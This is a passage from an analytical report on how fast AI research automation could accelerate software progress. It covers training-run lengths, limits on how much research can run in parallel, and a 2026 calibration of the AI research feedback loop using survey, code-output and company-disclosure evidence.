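Forethought also built a simulation in which full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days. The company then moves half of its training compute to research and uses the other half to keep training the model. After 60 days, better algorithms make each unit of new training four times as effective as at the start, but the model's total effective training has grown by only 60 percent because the original 100 days still make up most of it. The table shows how many months software takes to become infinite in this simulation and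 in a version with a shorter initial run.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | 30-day initial run | 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the takeoff 2 to 3.5 times as long. Waiting explains only part of this increase, because the version without retraining puts all of the computing into research, so it starts with twice the research effort. The rows also start at different speeds, and the fastest row has a starting doubling time of two weeks.

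The two approaches differ mainly in when training runs get shorter. In the simple calculation, AI takes over research gradually and companies shorten their training runs along the way, so the runs are already brief by the time research is fully automated. In the simulation, full automation comes as a surprise. Forethought concludes that a takeoff of under ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when the takeoff begins, but much more plausible if they take a month or less.

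Shortening training runs would not use up much of the progress in efficiency. Cutting training from three months to one week requires a 13-fold efficiency gain, which is just under four of the 20 doublings in a million-fold gain. But gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make models more capable, so a company that does this before full automation has to accept weaker models than its chips could produce, and its competitors may not do the same.

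### Improving a model without retraining it

A company can avoid the wait for a new model to be trained by fine-tuning an existing model, building better tools around it or compressing it to run on less compute. Compression has the most direct effect, because the company can run more AI researchers the same day. Forethought leaves these improvements out of the retraining simulation but acknowledges that, if they are large enough, they could allow a very fast takeoff.

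It is unknown how far these methods can go. Chan and colleagues list repeated improvement of the same model as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but find it unclear how much it would help. Even if each technique for improving an existing model were worth a fivefold increase in training compute and the gains multiplied perfectly, a company would need about nine techniques to match a million-fold increase. Many would overlap, and some work only on certain tasks. These methods could plausibly provide the first several doublings within weeks, but the rest would probably require training a new model.

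### Doing more research at the same time

Shorter rounds don't help if the work within each round can't go faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overstate what a very large workforce can do at once. In these models, the crowding exponent λ makes each extra researcher less useful but doesn't limit how fast progress can go. With a λ of 0.3, a million times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a large enough workforce could achieve any amount of progress in an afternoon.

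Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. Engineers can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many join the project, because they have to find a possible improvement, install and test it, and then use the results to plan the next one. Much of AI research is also sequential. For example, each step of a training run depends on the one before. More chips allow a company to run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can reduce the time each experiment's sequence of steps takes.

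Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine their findings. AI systems can share code and experimental records without years of education, so switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

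Trammell's model adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises slowly enough, research reaches a higher growth rate and stays there.

Suppose the standard model includes such a ceiling, which rises by p doublings with each doubling of software and already limits research on the day of full automation. Growth then accelerates only if r · p is above 1. With r at 1.9, the central estimate for language models, p must be above 0.53. If p is 0.6 and software starts at one doubling a month without crowding, a million-fold gain takes about a year, compared with three months without the ceiling.

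Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, so an r above 1 no longer establishes that growth would accelerate, though an r below 1 still implies that it wouldn't on a fixed stock of hardware. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how many agents can share a problem before they start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The ceiling applies only to the number of researchers, so it would slow a takeoff less if AI systems became much better at choosing what to work on.

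### Which takeoffs of a few weeks are still possible

If training takes three months on the day of full automation, a takeoff that depends on new models can't finish within weeks at any value of r, because the first improved model takes three months to arrive. With r at 1.2 and a million-fold gain as the target, even the fastest start in Forethought's range needs a second round. Monthly rounds would shorten that takeoff to three months, which most people still wouldn't describe as weeks.

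Takeoffs of six to eight weeks remain possible only if software is doubling about every three days at the start and improvements feed back into research within about a week. Companies would have to shorten their training runs before full automation, or get most of the gain from improving existing models. Both are possible, but such short rounds would be hard to sustain over 20 doublings because large models need testing and some training steps must happen in sequence. A takeoff of several months to a year fits the length of training runs much better.

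Long rounds also make progress less even. In the case with a three-day doubling time and three-month rounds, the whole million-fold gain arrives in two upgrades. People outside the company might see no change for three months and then face a system built on software more than a thousand times better. They would have more time in total than in a six-week takeoff, but fewer intermediate systems to learn from.

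## A 2026 calibration: is the loop already strong enough?

By a rough calculation that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, AI probably doesn't yet help researchers enough for software progress to keep speeding up by itself while people still do much of the work. On their figures, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to make research about 15 percent more productive, but since early 2025 the increase has averaged about 9 percent per point. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that software improves threefold a year. If it improves 10-fold, as one recent estimate has it, the requirement falls to 7 percent, which the 9 percent would meet. But the 9 percent comes from a poll of Anthropic's own staff and is probably too high, and more careful estimates of productivity fall short of even the lower requirement.

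### Three links in the loop

Most models built around r begin on the day AI systems replace the last human researcher. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that speeds up even if the number of people and the amount of hardware stay constant. That can happen at any stage of automation. Leaving out slower loops through the wider economy, their condition is

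return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software > 1

All three terms are elasticities. The first, r, is estimated by dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort, which includes people's work and the compute used to run experiments and AI researchers. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes 1 percent more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when software improves by 1 percent.

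The standard model assumes that doubling software doubles the research workforce, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only r matters. Before full automation, their product can be much smaller. If a doubling of software raised total research effort by only a tenth of a doubling, r would have to be above 10 for the loop to cross the threshold. The second term should rise as AI takes over more tasks. The loop could therefore cross the threshold before AI replaces all human researchers, or stay below it even afterward if experiments run short of compute.

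### Where the 15 and 9 percent come from

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year. They assume research effort triples too, because staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. These equal growth rates imply a return to research of exactly 1, close to the 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill calculated from OpenAI's staff and compute.

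They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on a single scale. Across models, each doubling of training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. They treat each point as a fixed percentage increase in capability, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. They also assume that better software raises the index as much as an equal gain in compute. This may overstate the effect of software if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the measured software progress worked only at large scale.

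With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time software doubles. A doubling of software adds 4.5 points, so each point has to add about 15 percent to research effort (nearly 17 percent if the gains compound). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

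To get the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear boost at the start of this period and a fourfold boost by the end, which is what Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold boost is two doublings, which spread over 16 points come to about 9 percent a point. On these numbers, doubling software raises research effort by 0.56 of a doubling. Since the return is 1, the loop is as strong as one with an r of 0.56 in the standard model.

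An average over 16 points can hide a steep rise at the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the recent rate would already be 15 percent. Something like this may have happened, since code contributed per Anthropic staff member was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues rely on this calculation when they write that gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

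### If software is improving faster

Cunningham and colleagues list several competing estimates of how fast software improves, but they publish no formal sensitivity analysis. The table shows what their formula gives for each estimate when all other inputs stay the same. These calculations are new and don't come from their paper.

| Software growth per year | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Required gain per point | Equivalent r at the 9 percent rate |
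|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | main training run, small scale | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | main training run, largest scale | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | main training run | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | all software improvements | 1.14 | 13.5% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | all software improvements | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The answer changes if software growth exceeds about sevenfold a year. Nothing in the table rules out growth that fast, and the two estimates that cover all software improvements differ by almost a factor of three.

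Raising only software growth is a little unfair, though, because research effort may have sped up too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out, since nobody outside the company knows how large the share is. If running these agents took up an average of 5 percent of all research spending over those six months, research effort would have been growing nearly fivefold a year. Even with software improving 10-fold a year, the requirement would then be about 10 percent, just above the current figure, so the answer would return to no.

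### How much more productive are the researchers?

The fourfold boost comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, respondents compared their output using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. The calculation's inputs also don't match, because the poll was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points run to Opus 4.8.

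People are bad at this kind of estimate. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately. Someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week works much faster, but adds little value if the project hardly needs one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

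Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on self-reports by estimating uplift from the eightfold rise in code output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half hasn't sped up, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are instead modeled as complements or substitutes. This is partly luck, since the first-order effect of substitution cancels out when code output has risen about 7.4-fold. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and to around 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree.

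The formula needs the rise in total research effort, including compute, so even a perfect measure of researchers' output would be the wrong input. AI can raise that output without giving a company more chips, so research overall speeds up less than labor does. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which a 2.8-fold gain in labor makes research and development 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace takes a 3.5-fold gain. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a doubling takes about a fivefold gain. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which Redwood finds very hard to believe. Under either Greenblatt's rule or Redwood's guess, a true fourfold gain in labor would mean about 4 or 5 percent per index point instead of 9.

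The table spreads each uplift over the same 16 points.

| Evidence | Uplift | Average gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, overall research and development | 1.77 times | 3.6% |
| METR survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 times | 2 to 4% |
| Kwa, researchers' output | 2.5 times | 6% |
| Anthropic poll, researchers' output | 4 times | 9% |
| Code per person at Anthropic | 8 times | 13% |

The uplift would have to be nearly 12-fold for the average to reach 15 percent. Of the figures in the table, only the poll and the raw count of code exceed the 7 percent that 10-fold software growth would require, and both overstate how much more research gets done. So the reversal requires both very fast software growth and a boost to researchers about as large as they believe it is. However, if crowding is heavy, a 1.77-fold gain in pace reflects a larger gain in effort, and 3.6 percent is too low.

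### What the spending implies

A second way to estimate the response of research effort also suggests that 9 percent is too high. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and running AI systems imply that one index point makes AI labor more useful by the same amount as running it with 15 to 30 percent more compute. If a company spends its budget well, total research effort rises by that percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running AI.

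At the upper estimate, reaching 15 percent a point would then require a company to spend half of its research budget on running AI. At the lower estimate, it would require slightly more than the entire budget. Even 9 percent would require 29 to 58 percent of the budget. But if OpenAI's share of research compute for coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, it can't have been above 1 percent at the start of the year. Either the boost was much smaller than staff reported, or the trade-off estimates (from 2023) are badly out of date, or companies were spending far too little on running AI. The last would help explain why they then increased that spending so fast.

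Extra spending may produce less progress than the formula implies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but stalled after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept making progress at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. If agents find only the easy improvements, running more of them adds little, however cheap they become.

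### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

In 2026 the companies published far more than before about their use of AI in research, although most of it measures activity. In February, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether AI could automate research, because most of the tests had become too easy for its models. By June it was reporting that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, introduced three regular measures: how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

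That post is the source of the rise from 1 to 26 percent in the share of research and development that AI leads. This share can't go straight into the calibration because it doesn't measure how much AI sped up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. But Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that AI also took part in over 90 percent of the research, and the 26 percent figure doesn't capture any speedup from that wider involvement.

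OpenAI's figures are closer to the inputs the model requires. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, so running AI may no longer be the minor expense next to salaries that the calibration assumes. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but the company doesn't say by how much.

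Researchers there also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they had much more compute. People still intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning.

The published evidence is thinnest on judgment. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. Its best model beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Using only moments when the researcher had done badly favors the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

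Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. In August it still didn't believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November METR released an outside assessment that put the company's AI development at around twice the speed of a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. These statements are compatible because the first two compare research with and without AI, while the third compares two years in which the company's resources may also have changed.

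The difference matters for the threshold because adding chips also speeds up progress. Kwa gives an example in which compute grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. Research input would grow about fivefold, but AI's contribution alone would only double it.

### A threshold that research could cross twice

Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. The condition describes the loop at only one moment. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of research than others, which could produce bursts of growth that then stall.

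Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even a million-fold improvement in that process would only double overall efficiency, because the other process would still need as much compute as before. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress could therefore accelerate for several months as agents optimized whatever is easy to measure, then slow until they learned to improve the rest.

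Acceleration might also stay narrow. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI software, and those may be easier to train than skills whose results take months to judge. AI could then get better at AI research very quickly while its effect on medicine or the economy grew at an ordinary pace. But a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far less data, and the acceleration would then spread to other fields.

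### The data that would narrow the estimate

Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from AI capability to the rate of software progress the most uncertain part. Judging by the tables above, uncertainty about software growth matters about as much. Raising growth from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year cuts the requirement by a factor of 2.5, and the current figure varies by about the same factor across the plausible range of uplift.

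Companies could answer much of the first question by publishing how much compute they used to train each model since 2024. Outsiders know how capable the models are but have to guess the training compute. Measurements at several scales would be even more useful, because they would separate improvements that need ever larger computers from those that would still work on fixed hardware.

The next item on the list is how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to running AI. Data on the split would be unusually valuable because the calculation uses it twice, for the growth of research effort and for how much that effort responds to better AI. Anthropic's new measure of compute allocation may be a start, though compute is only part of the budget.

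Randomized experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose would be the ideal way to measure AI's effect on research itself, but they would be expensive. A cheap substitute is to ask research managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. METR likewise recommends asking managers about the value their teams produce, instead of asking individuals how much faster they feel. Repeating such studies with each new model would matter more than getting any single answer right, because the calibration depends on how much the latest index point adds, and so far the only figure available for it is an average over 16 points.

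Some of this evidence exists but remains secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and let them publish their main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to put it together.
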